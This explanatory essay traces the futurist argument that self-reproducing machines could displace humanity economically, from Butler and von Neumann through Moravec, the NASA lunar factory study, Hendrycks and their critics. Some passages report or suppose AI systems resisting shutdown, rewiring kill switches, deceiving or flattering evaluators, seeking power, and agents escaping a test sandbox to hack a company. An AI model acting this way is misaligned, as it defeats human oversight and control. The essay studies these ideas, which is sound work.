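# The argument of 1980s and 1990s futurists that self-reproducing machines would displace humanity

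## What did the displacement argument claim, and where did it come from?

The displacement argument is the claim that machines will replace humans by outcompeting and outnumbering them, without needing to attack them. Several scientists and technologists put forward versions of it in the 1980s and 1990s. They expected machines to spread as a successful species or firm does, through reproduction, selection and trade. The conquest argument is the separate claim that machines will take power from humans by deliberate force, sabotage or deception. Humans can end up no longer in charge either way, but the two arguments need different rebuttals. A critic can answer the conquest argument by showing that machines would have no motive to attack. This doesn't answer the displacement argument, because machines could replace humans without such a motive, as tractors replaced farm horses.

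Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the argument its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988) and extended it in *Robot* (1999). He described displacement as a genetic takeover, in which machines and culture replace DNA as the carrier of inheritance. In *Artificial Life* (1990), the physicist Farmer and the lawyer Belin predicted that organisms designed by humans would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years and might then compete with people. The economist Robin Hanson worked out in the late 1990s what growth theory implies for wages and output once machines can do human jobs. The artificial intelligence researcher Hugo de Garis, who set out his case at book length in *The Artilect War* (2005), agreed that machines could far surpass humans but expected humans to fight a war over whether to build them.

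Without each writer's particulars, the displacement argument runs as follows.

1. Machines reach human competence at the work an economy depends on, including the design and repair of machines.
2. They can then produce more machines, so that their numbers no longer depend on human labour.
3. They multiply and improve faster than humans do.
4. They win the resources that both they and humans need, such as land, energy and materials.
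5. Humans dwindle in number, or live on at the machines' sufferance.

The first three steps concern engineering, but step 4 concerns ownership and does not follow from them. If people owned a billion machines and received everything the machines made, those people would be rich. The argument therefore also assumes that machines, or the firms they run, will come to hold resources and spend them on their own expansion.

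### How a machine can copy itself

Step 2 struck many people as impossible. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, collected the usual objections. One is that a machine may only be able to build things simpler than itself, as an automated assembly line can make a car but no number of cars can make an assembly line. Another is that a machine that copies itself must contain a description of itself, and since that description is part of the machine, it must also be described, and so on without end.

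The mathematician John von Neumann answered both objections in the late 1940s. His scheme has a constructor, which builds whatever its instructions specify; a copier, which duplicates instructions without interpreting them; and a stored description of the constructor and copier. The constructor reads the description and builds a second constructor and copier, with an empty memory. The copier then duplicates the description and places the duplicate in that memory, and the parent switches its offspring on. This avoids the regress because the machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a pattern to copy, so the description does not have to describe itself. The offspring is also as complex as the parent, which answers the first objection. Living cells work in much the same way. A cell interprets its DNA to make proteins, and separately copies the DNA for the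 daughter cell.

Von Neumann at first described a self-reproducing machine as a physical device in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against a memory tape, throws it back if it is the wrong one, and joins the right ones together. He never made that version rigorous. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam suggested that he use an infinite checkerboard instead, where each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. Von Neumann designed a pattern that could construct any passive pattern on the board, including a copy of itself.

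The checkerboard proof showed that self-reproduction is logically possible, but it left two gaps that matter for the displacement argument. Freitas and Gilbreath note that von Neumann barely addressed whether such machines would improve over generations, which is half of step 3. The spare-parts version also assumes that the machine's surroundings contain finished components. A real self-reproducing machine, one that makes a working copy of itself from materials around it, has to mine raw materials and turn them into components.

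### The lunar factory and the problem of closure

A NASA team addressed that second gap in the summer of 1980, spending ten weeks sketching a factory that could land on the Moon as a "seed", expand using lunar soil and sunlight, and then make further seeds. Paving robots would melt soil into basalt slabs for a floor. Mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around it and carry the soil to a chemical plant, which would separate the elements. Other sections would cast and machine parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The seed would weigh 100 tons, cover a disc 120 metres across, draw about 1.7 megawatts and make its own weight in new machinery every year.

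The team started by assuming a mass of 100 tons and a replication time of one year. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, give the reasons for the mass: NASA could plausibly have launched that much, many of the subsystems seemed unlikely to shrink much further in proportion, earlier studies had reached similar figures, and a former head of NASA had used the number in public. The team chose one year for similar reasons. It then checked the mass by adding up estimates for the parts, which came to between 63 and 146 tons, and called the figures crude. The team claimed only a tentative proof of principle, but Farmer and Belin wrote eight years after the study that it had "concluded" that 100 tons on the lunar surface would be enough.

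The NASA study's more lasting contribution was its analysis of closure, the share of its own parts, energy and information that a self-reproducing system can supply itself. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space, which did not aim at replication, had put attainable closure at 90 to 96 per cent by mass. Engineers called the remainder "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. According to Freitas and Merkle, the NASA team aimed for complete closure in materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily in information, since people on Earth might still direct the work. The design included a microchip plant, which made up 7 of its 100 tons.

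To test closure in materials, the team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. It compared three lists of required elements. In every case, more than 90 per cent closure took between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil, but the last few per cent took much more. The team's own design, which used only 18 elements, reached 100 per cent at 45 kilograms, while a factory that needed the 84 elements in the list drawn from United States industry would have to process 2,984. Closure is therefore far easier for a factory designed to use few and common elements. The calculation shows that the soil contains the necessary elements, but not that a robot could turn them into a working microchip.

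Parts raise a harder question, because every new machine tool needs parts of its own. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of part, and making each one requires on average *m* further kinds that the factory does not yet have. Each of those requires *m* more, so the total is 1,000 × (1 + *m* + *m*² + …). If *m* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the factory can never close. If *m* is below 1, the sum is 1,000 / (1 − *m*), which is 2,000 kinds of part when *m* is 0.5 and 10,000 when it is 0.9. The team stated this condition but admitted that nobody knew the smallest size at which a machine economy could sustain itself. The later engineering paper *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats near-complete closure as the most critical issue, since the factory must make all its components and the tools that make them.

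Industry on Earth could also reach closure, and this matters more for the displacement argument than anything on the Moon. Taken as a whole, and including its human workers, it already makes all of its own machines. If machines took over the human jobs, the whole economy would become a self-reproducing machine, although no single robot in it could copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath called this "superautomation" and warned that the world was probably heading there whether or not anyone built a lunar factory. Farmer and Belin thought they could already see it in the Macintosh computer, which they said came from factories with virtually no human intervention. Automated assembly is easy to mistake for closure, but people still mined the metals, built the factory and designed the chips.

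### Thirty-three doublings

Once closure is complete, the number of machines can grow very quickly. If one machine copies itself once a year, and its copies do the same, there are 2ⁿ machines after *n* years. After 32 years there are about 4.3 billion, and a year later there are about 8.6 billion, more than the roughly 8.2 billion humans now alive. The last doubling of the human population, from 4 to 8 billion, took 48 years, from 1974 to 2022.

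The result depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting number. A machine that needs five years to copy itself would take 165 years to overtake humanity, while starting with a thousand machines instead of one would save only ten doublings. Cooperation also speeds up growth. Freitas and Gilbreath compared seeds that each build their own copy with seeds that all work together on the next one, so that *N* seeds finish it in 1/*N* of a year. Unpacking the original seed takes up the first working year.

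| Working years | Seeds, each building its own copy | Seeds, all building together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 83 |
| 10 | 512 | 12,367 |
| 15 | 16,384 | 1,835,426 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 272,401,372 |

Working alone, the seeds would pass 8.2 billion in the 34th working year; working together, in the 24th.

If the machines were NASA seeds, physical limits would stop this doubling before it finished. About 3 billion seeds would cover the entire Moon, so there would not be enough room to complete the 32nd doubling. On Earth, 8.6 billion seeds, each a disc 120 metres across, would cover about two-thirds of the dry land and draw some seven hundred times the power that humanity uses today. Growth would also slow before the space was full, because a factory surrounded by others has nowhere to put a copy. Two members of the summer study argued from geometry that the doubling would then give way to growth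 in proportion to the square of the elapsed time. The team replied that factories could keep doubling for longer by passing materials inward and rearranging themselves.

These limits are much weaker if factories make robots as well as more factories. A 100-ton seed that makes its own weight each year could produce a thousand 100-kilogram robots in that time. After 23 doublings there would be 8.4 million such factories, which could build more robots in the next year than there are people. The factories would occupy an area about the size of Portugal and use less power than humanity does now, not counting the power the robots would need. So land and energy do not rule out step 3, assuming the stated replication time and complete closure.

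Incomplete closure limits growth more strongly. If 4 per cent of each factory's mass had to come from human suppliers, those 8.4 million factories would need about 34 million tons of chips, bearings and instruments. The machines could multiply only as fast as people were willing to make and sell these parts, and the suppliers could stop the growth by refusing. The displacement argument therefore depends on the machines making the last few per cent themselves, which was the most expensive part of closure in the NASA calculations.

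The team also considered deliberate controls on reproduction. Engineers could write a limit on the number of generations into each factory's instructions, or cut its main power supply with a signal from Earth. The team trusted these controls for large factories in the near term. It was much less sure they would work on an intelligent machine that could repair itself, because such a machine might also be able to find the power switch and rewire it.

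It also raised concerns about unsupervised reproduction. If one machine began to put copying itself ahead of its assigned work, and its copies inherited that behavior, they would soon make up most of the population, even if no machine had that goal. This is one way to supply the missing premise in step 4, because it explains how machines might come to spend resources on multiplying. However, it depends on heritable variation, and engineers can check a copied program against the original bit by bit. Freitas and Gilbreath thought the danger lay mainly on Earth, where a freely replicating system could compete with people for living space and energy, rather than in space, where there would be no established human presence.

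### Earlier versions, from Butler to Jastrow

The idea that machines might succeed humans is about as old as the theory of evolution by natural selection. The English writer Samuel Butler read Darwin's *Origin of Species* while living in New Zealand. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper dated 13 June 1863, he traced "mechanical life" back to the lever, the wedge and the pulley, as a naturalist traces a species back to its ancestors. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a 2018 history of such ideas by Taylor and Dorin, reports that Butler thought humans were creating their own successors and would come to stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to humans. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, at least while the machines relied on humans for fuel, repair and reproduction.

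In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler came even closer to the later argument. He observed that machines reproduce collectively, since other machines make nearly all of them, and that people drive the process by spending money and thought on making machines "breed" better. In this account, machines displace people through the market, without attacking them. Butler did not explain how a machine could carry a description of itself or do without human labor, and he gave no rate of growth.

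Taylor and Dorin found other parts of the argument in works from the next ninety years. Around 1867 the young Alfred Marshall, later a founder of modern economics, described a learning machine that might make others like itself, with small variations on which natural selection could act. His paper was not published until 1994. In 1879 George Eliot raised the prospect of mass unemployment. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined space colonies that reproduce and compete for sunlight and asteroids, although people would live inside them. In S. Fowler Wright's story *Automata*, from the same year, machines design their own offspring and take over as the next stage of evolution.

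Several of the best-known stories fall on the other side of the distinction. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English, the robots rise against their makers, and in Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), self-manufacturing weapons escape the control of the army that built them. Farmer and Belin included both ideas in one text. They expected economic incentives to bring about artificial life, but they most feared a military scenario in which nations deploy self-reproducing weapons and then find that they cannot dismantle them.

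I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, supplied the other half of step 3. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), he reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Good said little about machines multiplying in number or competing for land and energy, and he did not present the outcome as a defeat. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

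Robert Jastrow, an American physicist and the first director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, argued in *The Enchanted Loom* (1981) that silicon-based intelligence would be the next stage in the history of life, since computers were improving within years while the human brain had stopped growing. He thought some humans might join it by transferring their minds into machines. Jastrow described machines succeeding humans without a war, but he gave no working account of how silicon minds would reproduce, earn a living or gain control of the resources that people depend on. Moravec, a roboticist who had spent years working on machines that could cross a room, took up that problem in *Mind Children* (1988).

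## Why did Moravec think machines would take over evolution from genes?

Moravec took his central idea from a theory about the origin of life by A. G. Cairns-Smith, a chemist at the University of Glasgow. Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things on Earth to evolve were clay crystals, and that RNA and DNA later replaced them as the carriers of heredity. He called such a replacement a genetic takeover. Moravec thought a second takeover was under way, in which human culture would replace DNA once machines could carry it without help from people.

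### The clay hypothesis

By the 1960s biochemists knew that the nucleic acids, DNA and RNA, carry a cell's hereditary information and that proteins do most of its chemical work. A cell needs proteins to copy its DNA, but the instructions for making those proteins are in the DNA. *Clays and the Origin of Life*, a 2022 review of the experiments, explains that this arrangement seemed too elaborate to be the original one. Most researchers looked for a simpler system made of nucleic acids or proteins, while Cairns-Smith looked at crystals.

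Clay crystals form readily from water containing dissolved minerals. A crystal grows and breaks, and each piece grows again, which is a crude form of reproduction. If each new layer copied the flaws in the atomic arrangement of the layer beneath, those flaws could act as hereditary information, and selection could act on them. *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, Tyler's collection of references to the theory, quotes the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who imagined clay growing in porous sandstone. Crystals that were too loose would wash away, and those that were too dense would block the water that fed them.

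In Cairns-Smith's account, some organic molecules would have stuck to the clay crystals and helped them grow, so clays that promoted those molecules would have spread. Eventually one of the molecules, RNA or something like it, could copy itself without the clay. It stored information far more efficiently, and the clay was no longer needed. Cairns-Smith compared the clay to the scaffolding that builders use to put up a stone arch and then remove.

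But Maynard Smith and Szathmáry rejected the theory, because nobody had convincingly shown that clay crystals pass on their flaws, and even if they do, clay might never become complex enough to produce RNA. Later work has not confirmed the theory. *Setting the geological scene for the origin of life*, a review of the field, reports that one experiment seemed to support Cairns-Smith but could not be replicated. Clay still has a smaller role in origin-of-life research, as a surface that may have helped organic molecules join into chains, a proposal that *The Origin of Life* credits to the chemist James Ferris.

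This weakens Moravec's argument less than it might seem to. The physicist Paul Davies, also in Tyler's collection, thought the evidence for clay very thin but the principle of genetic takeover sound, and many researchers believe that RNA carried heredity before DNA did. But a takeover four billion years ago would show only that takeovers are possible, and whether another has begun depends on what culture and machines are doing now.

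### Culture as a second inheritance

Moravec presented his version in September 1987 at a workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos, in a talk called "Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway". Cairns-Smith spoke at the same meeting, according to Yaeger's *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos* (1987), and Farmer gave the closing summary. Moravec published the talk as a chapter in 1989, a year after he had used the same comparison near the start of *Mind Children*. The biologist Richard Dawkins had already made it in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), where he remarked that culture changes many orders of magnitude faster than DNA and wondered whether computers might lead a new takeover that would leave DNA behind.

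*Mind Children* starts from the fact that people inherit knowledge as well as genes. Their distant ancestors relied almost entirely on genes, but people now also depend on culture, the knowledge that passes from mind to mind through example, speech, books and computers. Culture still needs human bodies, because somebody has to read the books, repair the machines and teach the next generation. Moravec expected machines to do more of this work every year. Once they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture would pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, completing the takeover. DNA would then be "out of a job", although Moravec wrote in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that libraries at least would still store it.

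The parallel with clay is fairly close. In Cairns-Smith's account, organic molecules began as aids to the clay and eventually no longer needed it. Moravec expected the same of tools, which began as aids to human survival but would eventually be able to continue without humans.

Moravec also claimed that culture already holds far more information than the genes do. A rough calculation supports this. The human genome has about 3 billion letters drawn from an alphabet of four, which comes to about 750 megabytes. A library of a million books, with a megabyte of text in each, holds more than a thousand times as much. But volume is a poor guide to importance, since a person can live without nearly all of those books but not without a working genome. Moravec's argument therefore also requires culture to take over functions that genes used to perform.

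There is some evidence that culture is taking over from genes in human evolution. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Genes take a back seat as culture drives human evolution forward* (2025), the evolutionary researcher Timothy Waring argues that Caesarean sections and fertility treatments let people survive and have children when biology alone would not have allowed it. Waring and his colleague Zachary Wood speculate, in a passage McCall quoted in *Discover*, that genes will eventually become "secondary structures" that culture governs. In the future they describe, however, genes still build human bodies and people still carry the culture.

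Culture may be unable to stray far from what keeps people alive as long as people carry it. Genes build the minds that absorb culture, so if a custom leaves its followers with fewer descendants, natural selection will favour people who are less drawn to it. A paper on cultural transmission, which On Memetics discusses in *An argument against the possibility of a memetic takeover*, argued against the idea that culture could break free of genetic evolution. This genetic constraint holds only while culture has to pass through human minds. Moravec's argument therefore depends on machines that need no human help at all, which again raises the problem of complete closure.

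Mutual dependence could also end in a merger. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg's proposal that humans and AI might one day function as a single evolutionary individual, like the two microbes that fused to produce complex cells. Human genes would then remain part of whatever reproduces, much as mitochondria, which descend from one of those microbes, still carry some of their own DNA.

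The comparison with clay is flawed because people, unlike crystals, can foresee their replacement and act on it. Moravec acknowledged this difference at the end of *Mind Children*, where he wrote that natural selection was blind but humans had acquired partial sight and could guide it. He wanted them to use that ability to produce minds that saw further. But if people can guide the process, they can presumably also slow or redirect it, so the takeover isn't inevitable on Moravec's own account.

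### Farmer and Belin's directed evolution

Farmer and Belin examined this guided kind of evolution in more detail. They began with what would make an artificial thing alive, and listed eight properties:

- It is a pattern that persists while its atoms come and go.
- It reproduces, or has relatives that do, since a mule is alive.
- It stores a description of itself.
- It has a metabolism, which turns matter and energy into its own structure and activity.
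- It responds to its surroundings.
- Its parts depend on one another, so that it can die.
- It survives small disturbances.
- Its lineage can evolve.

They called the list far from adequate and considered life a matter of degree. They applied it to the computer viruses of the 1980s, which spread mainly on floppy disks, and found that a virus copies itself, stores its own code, senses changes in the computer and uses the computer's energy. The viruses fell short on the last two properties, because a random change to the code almost always broke it and improved versions came from human programmers.

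Farmer and Belin's forecast of fifty to a hundred years, or 2040 to 2090, reflects this gap. For hardware, they could extrapolate from computing power, which had grown about a thousandfold every twenty years. They estimated that the brain handles a trillion bits per second, based on 10 billion neurons at 100 bits per second each, and expected computers to match that by about 2025. An error of a factor of a thousand in the estimate would move the date by only twenty years. They had no such trend for software that could survive small changes and build on them. They expected artificial life to emerge fully by about 2050 if this software needed only a few conceptual breakthroughs, but thought it could take much longer if it needed a long run of specialised discoveries.

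Farmer and Belin expected artificial life to evolve very fast once it arrived, because its evolution would be partly Lamarckian. In Darwinian evolution, offspring differ from their parents at random, and selection keeps the variants that reproduce best. Offspring do not inherit what their parents have learned. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck wrongly thought that animals could pass on traits they acquired during their lives, so that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young. Farmer and Belin pointed out that culture does work this way, and that it had taken people to the Moon in perhaps fifty thousand years.

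Artificial life would extend the same process to the organism's body. In Farmer and Belin's version of the story, the giraffe realises that a longer neck would be useful and engineers its offspring to have one. At first humans would do this engineering for machines, as carmakers already do when they revise the blueprints of cars. Humans and machines would both benefit. Later the machines would revise their own designs.

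This meant a new kind of successor for humanity. Farmer and Belin observed that no species lasts forever and saw no reason why humans should be an exception. They thought that people would shape the first machines' form and innate drives, and that humanity's successors might turn out malevolent or wise depending on how well people did this. They considered even the good outcome bittersweet, comparing it to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, in which parents see their children become something greater and cannot follow them.

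### How much faster is directed change?

A recent model gives the claim about speed a mathematical form. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, credit Farmer and Belin with anticipating it. Each member of a lineage chooses one of two actions. In each generation the environment rewards the same action for everybody, so those who chose it leave *m* offspring and the others leave none. If the environment rewards action *a* with probability *p*, and a fraction *f* of the lineage chooses *a*, the lineage's expected growth rate is

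log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

This is highest when *f* equals *p*, because a lineage that puts everyone on one action dies out the first time the other one pays. The growth that a lineage loses by having the wrong *f* is

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

Suppose *a* succeeds 80 per cent of the time but the lineage still splits evenly. The loss is then about 0.19, so the lineage typically multiplies by about 18 per cent less each generation than one that matches the odds.

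The model compares three ways of closing this gap. Under Darwinian evolution, individuals do not change their behaviour, and the population adapts only as better-matched lineages outgrow the rest. With the figures above, a well-matched lineage that starts as one member in a million would take about 72 generations to make up half the population, or some 1,800 years for human generations. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. If each generation halved the distance between *f* and *p*, that distance would fall from 0.3 to below 0.01 in five generations. Under agent-directed evolution, each agent also searches for improvements by producing several variants of itself, testing them and keeping the best. This is the fastest of the three when learning is effective enough.

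Farmer and Belin were therefore right about speed, at least in this simple setting. But Lo and Zhao show that if the agents test their variants against the wrong target, more search only takes them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Natural selection can eventually correct the population, but perhaps slowly. Whoever sets the test therefore strongly influences where directed evolution leads, and for machines on sale that is at first the designer and the buyer.

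### Do designed machines undergo natural selection?

Moravec wrote of an evolutionary race between genes and machines without showing that machines undergo selection as biologists define it. The usual conditions for selection, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970, are that individuals vary, their offspring resemble them, and some variants survive and reproduce more than others.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet all three of these conditions. The systems will vary because companies will adapt them to different jobs. New systems inherit from old ones by reusing their code, data and designs, even though the old systems don't produce the new ones themselves. And people copy some systems widely and abandon others. He gave web browsers as an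 example. Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome. Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design has spread into a rival's product.

Designed products do seem to qualify, then, but the conditions are very weak. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as their formal basis, makes this clear. If *z* is a trait, *w* is the number of copies that an individual leaves and *w̄* is the average of *w*, then

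change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

The first term represents selection and depends on how the number of copies varies with the trait. The second covers any difference between an original and its copies. Suppose that half of all machines resist being switched off, and that they leave three copies each while the rest leave one. Selection raises their share from 50 to 75 per cent. If engineers then remove the trait from every new copy, the second term is minus 75 percentage points and the share falls to zero, even though Lewontin's conditions held throughout. The second term is usually small in wild populations, because mutations are rare and undirected, but in products it can easily be larger than the first.

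The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a similar point without the equation in *The Selfish Machine?*, their reply to Hendrycks. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a population can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. The most Darwinian populations have accurate copying, small random variations and inheritance from a few parents. AI development differs in most of these ways. Engineers make large, planned changes, and companies take ideas from their competitors, which mixes the lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more foresight guides a process, the less anyone can infer about it from blind selection in nature.

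The engineers in the example could remove the trait only because they had noticed it and wanted it gone. Hendrycks doubts that engineers will usually notice such traits and want to remove them.

### Does selection favour the machine or its buyer?

Hendrycks concludes that selection will favour selfish machines, meaning machines whose behaviour spreads their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. In this sense, he says, taking a human's job is often selfish. His argument is based on competition between the companies and governments that use AI. If one company tells its system never to break the law and another tells its system only to avoid getting caught, the second system has more options and will generally outperform the first, so rivals copy it. Companies that keep humans checking every decision lose to companies that don't. Considerate systems from careful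 developers would lose ground in the same way. Much of this is displacement, but Hendrycks also expects successful systems to deceive people and seek power, which belongs to the conquest argument.

However, intense competition does not always produce ruthless competitors. Dog breeders select strictly, but they have mostly selected for friendliness by stopping aggressive dogs from breeding. According to an article at Human Progress, an animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. Some breeders want aggressive dogs and get them. Similarly, the market will favour machines with the traits buyers want, which may be obedience in a household robot and aggression in a weapon.

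Domestication also shows that a species can multiply without gaining control, a distinction the displacement argument tends to blur. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the world's mammals by weight. Cattle have multiplied enormously because people find them useful, but they control nothing. Useful machines could likewise outnumber people without owning any land or energy.

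The weak point of the domestication argument is that buyers can select only for what they can see. Hendrycks points out that a product which merely appears useful will also sell. Maarten Boudry, who had co-written the earlier reply, denies that this gives today's systems any interest in deception. He argues in *What Does AI Want?* that once a chatbot is in use, its future copying does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. That is true of a single copy, but if a company builds each new version from the ones that users rated highest, a habit of flattering users will spread even though no copy aims at spreading. Selection then favours machines that pass the buyer's test, which is the wrong-target problem from Lo and Zhao's model.

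Boudry was responding to an April 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Szathmáry, who had rejected the clay theory. In the abstract, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They warn that evolvable AI may soon emerge from current trends. Such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, as Farmer and Belin had predicted. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, said in a statement that human control over their reproduction must be "absolute and complete".

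Both sides agree that machines which reproduced without human supervision would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close such machines are. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry counts present methods as domestication because people define the benchmarks and decide what to copy. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle and object that people will have to judge complex systems by outward behaviour alone. Boudry replies that breeders judged dogs that way for thousands of years. This is a fair answer, but dogs could not work out what breeders were testing for.

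Readers of Boudry's essay also pointed to July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that agents can slip out of human control for a time. It is much weaker evidence of evolution in the wild, which would require copies that survive on their own, differ from one another and leave different numbers of descendants. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for a measurable test of when a system is evolvable enough to need controls, because the line between controlled breeding and evolution in the wild is otherwise hard to police.

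Control over resources may matter more than control over design. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that people will at first decide which systems get computing power, and so which lineages grow, even when AI designs the next generation. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) asks when behaviour that benefits humans can spread among machines that never consider human welfare. In its model, people influence which machines reproduce by restoring some after failures and giving extra resources to those whose behaviour they favour.

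That influence lasts only while machines depend on people. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec expected machines eventually to run companies and do research as well as manual work. Machines could then buy and supply other machines. A company run by machines would choose equipment that helped it grow, and human preferences would affect its choices only to the extent that humans were still its customers.

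## How could robots squeeze humans out of a market without attacking them?

Companies run by machines would need land, energy and raw materials, as people do. In *Robot*, Moravec argued that this competition alone could end the human species, because the companies would bid up the price of what people need to live. Many readers know the passage from *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a *Wired* article by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He reprinted it as part of his own warning about technologies that copy themselves.

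Moravec wrote that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". His example was the native mammals of South America, which he believed had lost out to better-equipped mammals from the north. Similarly, he argued, robot industries in a completely free market would compete vigorously with one another for matter, energy and space, "incidentally" driving the price of all three beyond human reach. People who could no longer afford the necessities of life would die out.

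This differs from the conquest argument because the harm to humans is incidental. The robot firms are trying to beat each other, and people are outbid because they have the least money. Moravec also thought that humans would not be priced out right away, because governments could tax the robot industries and use the proceeds to support people, perhaps for a long time.

### An auction for land and energy

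The passage contains no figures, but a small example shows how the squeeze would work. Suppose a person needs land and energy that together cost 2,000 a year. A worker who earns 3,000 can pay for them and have 1,000 left over. Then suppose robot firms can make 10,000 a year from the same land and energy, after paying all their other costs. Each firm would be willing to pay up to 10,000 a year for them.

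A single firm would need to offer only a little more than 3,000 to outbid the worker, but competition between firms pushes the price higher. At 4,000, the winning firm makes a profit of 6,000, so a rival can offer 5,000 and still profit, and the bidding continues until the price is close to 10,000. The worker still earns 3,000, which now buys less than a third of what she needs, even though nobody has threatened her or taken her property.

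The same auction makes landowners rich. Someone who owns ten of these plots, with their energy, can live on one and rent out the other nine, and her rental income rises from 18,000 a year to 90,000. A man who owns a single plot collects no rent because he has to live on it, but higher prices can't force him out. Who is squeezed out therefore depends on who owns land. A robot firm would also fail if it rented a plot for 10,000 a year and made only 8,000 from it.

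For the squeeze to reach everyone, humans would have to own nothing or lose what they own. The simplest way to lose it is to sell. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a plot of land that brings in 10,000 a year is worth about 200,000. An owner who sells and invests the money can pay rent out of the interest. If he spends it, he becomes a tenant without that income, and his children will have to live on whatever they can earn.

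The example also assumes that the supply of land and energy is fixed. Energy supply can grow, and robots might be very good at building power stations. The price of energy would then settle near the cost of producing more. Land is harder to add, but some of it is less useful to people. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, expected automated companies to move to cheap sites that humans find too hot, too dry, too poisonous or too remote. Factories in a desert would barely affect the price of farmland until the desert was full. But if the factories covered 1 per cent of the desert and doubled every year, they would fill it in less than seven years, so landless people might have little warning.

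### The money that stops coming back

*The Age of Robots* also describes another way people could become poor among productive machines. Moravec expected robots to take over the primary industries, such as food production and manufacturing, while almost all humans worked to amuse other humans. A service economy works today, he argued, because workers in the primary industries buy services, and service providers use that money to buy essentials. As robots replace those workers, the money stops returning to the service providers, because robots don't engage in "frivolous consumption".

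Suppose farms and factories pay their workers 100 in wages. The workers spend 60 on goods and 40 on services, and the service workers spend their 40 on goods, so the farms and factories get all 100 back. If robots replace half the workers, wages fall to 50, the service workers receive 20, and sales of goods fall to 50. When robots replace the last worker, sales fall to zero, however much the robots can make. In what Moravec called the "ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that people had no money to buy.

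Moravec immediately pointed out that this leaves out the companies' owners, who receive dividends without working there. Under present law, a company can replace its workers but not its owners. If the 100 goes to shareholders, they can spend 60 on goods and 40 on services, as the workers did. He compared the result to classical and feudal times, with robots in place of slaves or serfs and capital in place of land. Between the owners and the robots, a population of commoners would make a living by serving the owners and trading with each other. He doubted that a majority with votes and free time would put up with this for long.

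Ownership decides the outcome here too, but the two arguments seem to disagree about prices. In 1993 Moravec wrote that prices for primary products "will plummet" because the products would cost less to make and consumers would have less to spend. In *Robot*, the prices of matter, energy and space rise until humans can't pay them.

*Robot* is about the price of inputs and the 1993 essay is about the price of finished goods, which resolves part of the conflict between them. Robots make labour cheaper, so a product whose cost is mostly labour can become cheaper even while land and energy become more expensive. The table follows two products that each cost 1,000 at the start, assuming that robots cut the cost of labour by nine-tenths and that land and energy become five times as expensive, as they do in the auction.

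| Product | Labour | Land and energy | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 950 falls to 95 | 50 rises to 250 | 345 |
| Food | 700 falls to 70 | 300 rises to 1,500 | 1,570 |

With these figures, a product becomes cheaper only if labour made up more than about 82 per cent of its original cost. People could then find that furniture is cheap but they can't afford food. This only partly supports Moravec's argument, because he listed food among the primary industries whose prices would plummet, and food can't become both much cheaper and too expensive to buy.

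The remaining disagreement between the 1993 essay and *Robot* is about who does the spending. In the 1993 essay, robots buy nothing for themselves, and companies get most of their income from "choosy human customers". A company without customers has no reason to bid for more land. In *Robot*, the industries buy matter, energy and space for their own use, with money they can earn by trading with each other. A mine could sell metal to a robot maker and buy robots with the money, and both could keep growing without selling anything to a person. If humans have become too poor to buy much, the 10,000 in the auction has to come from such trade.

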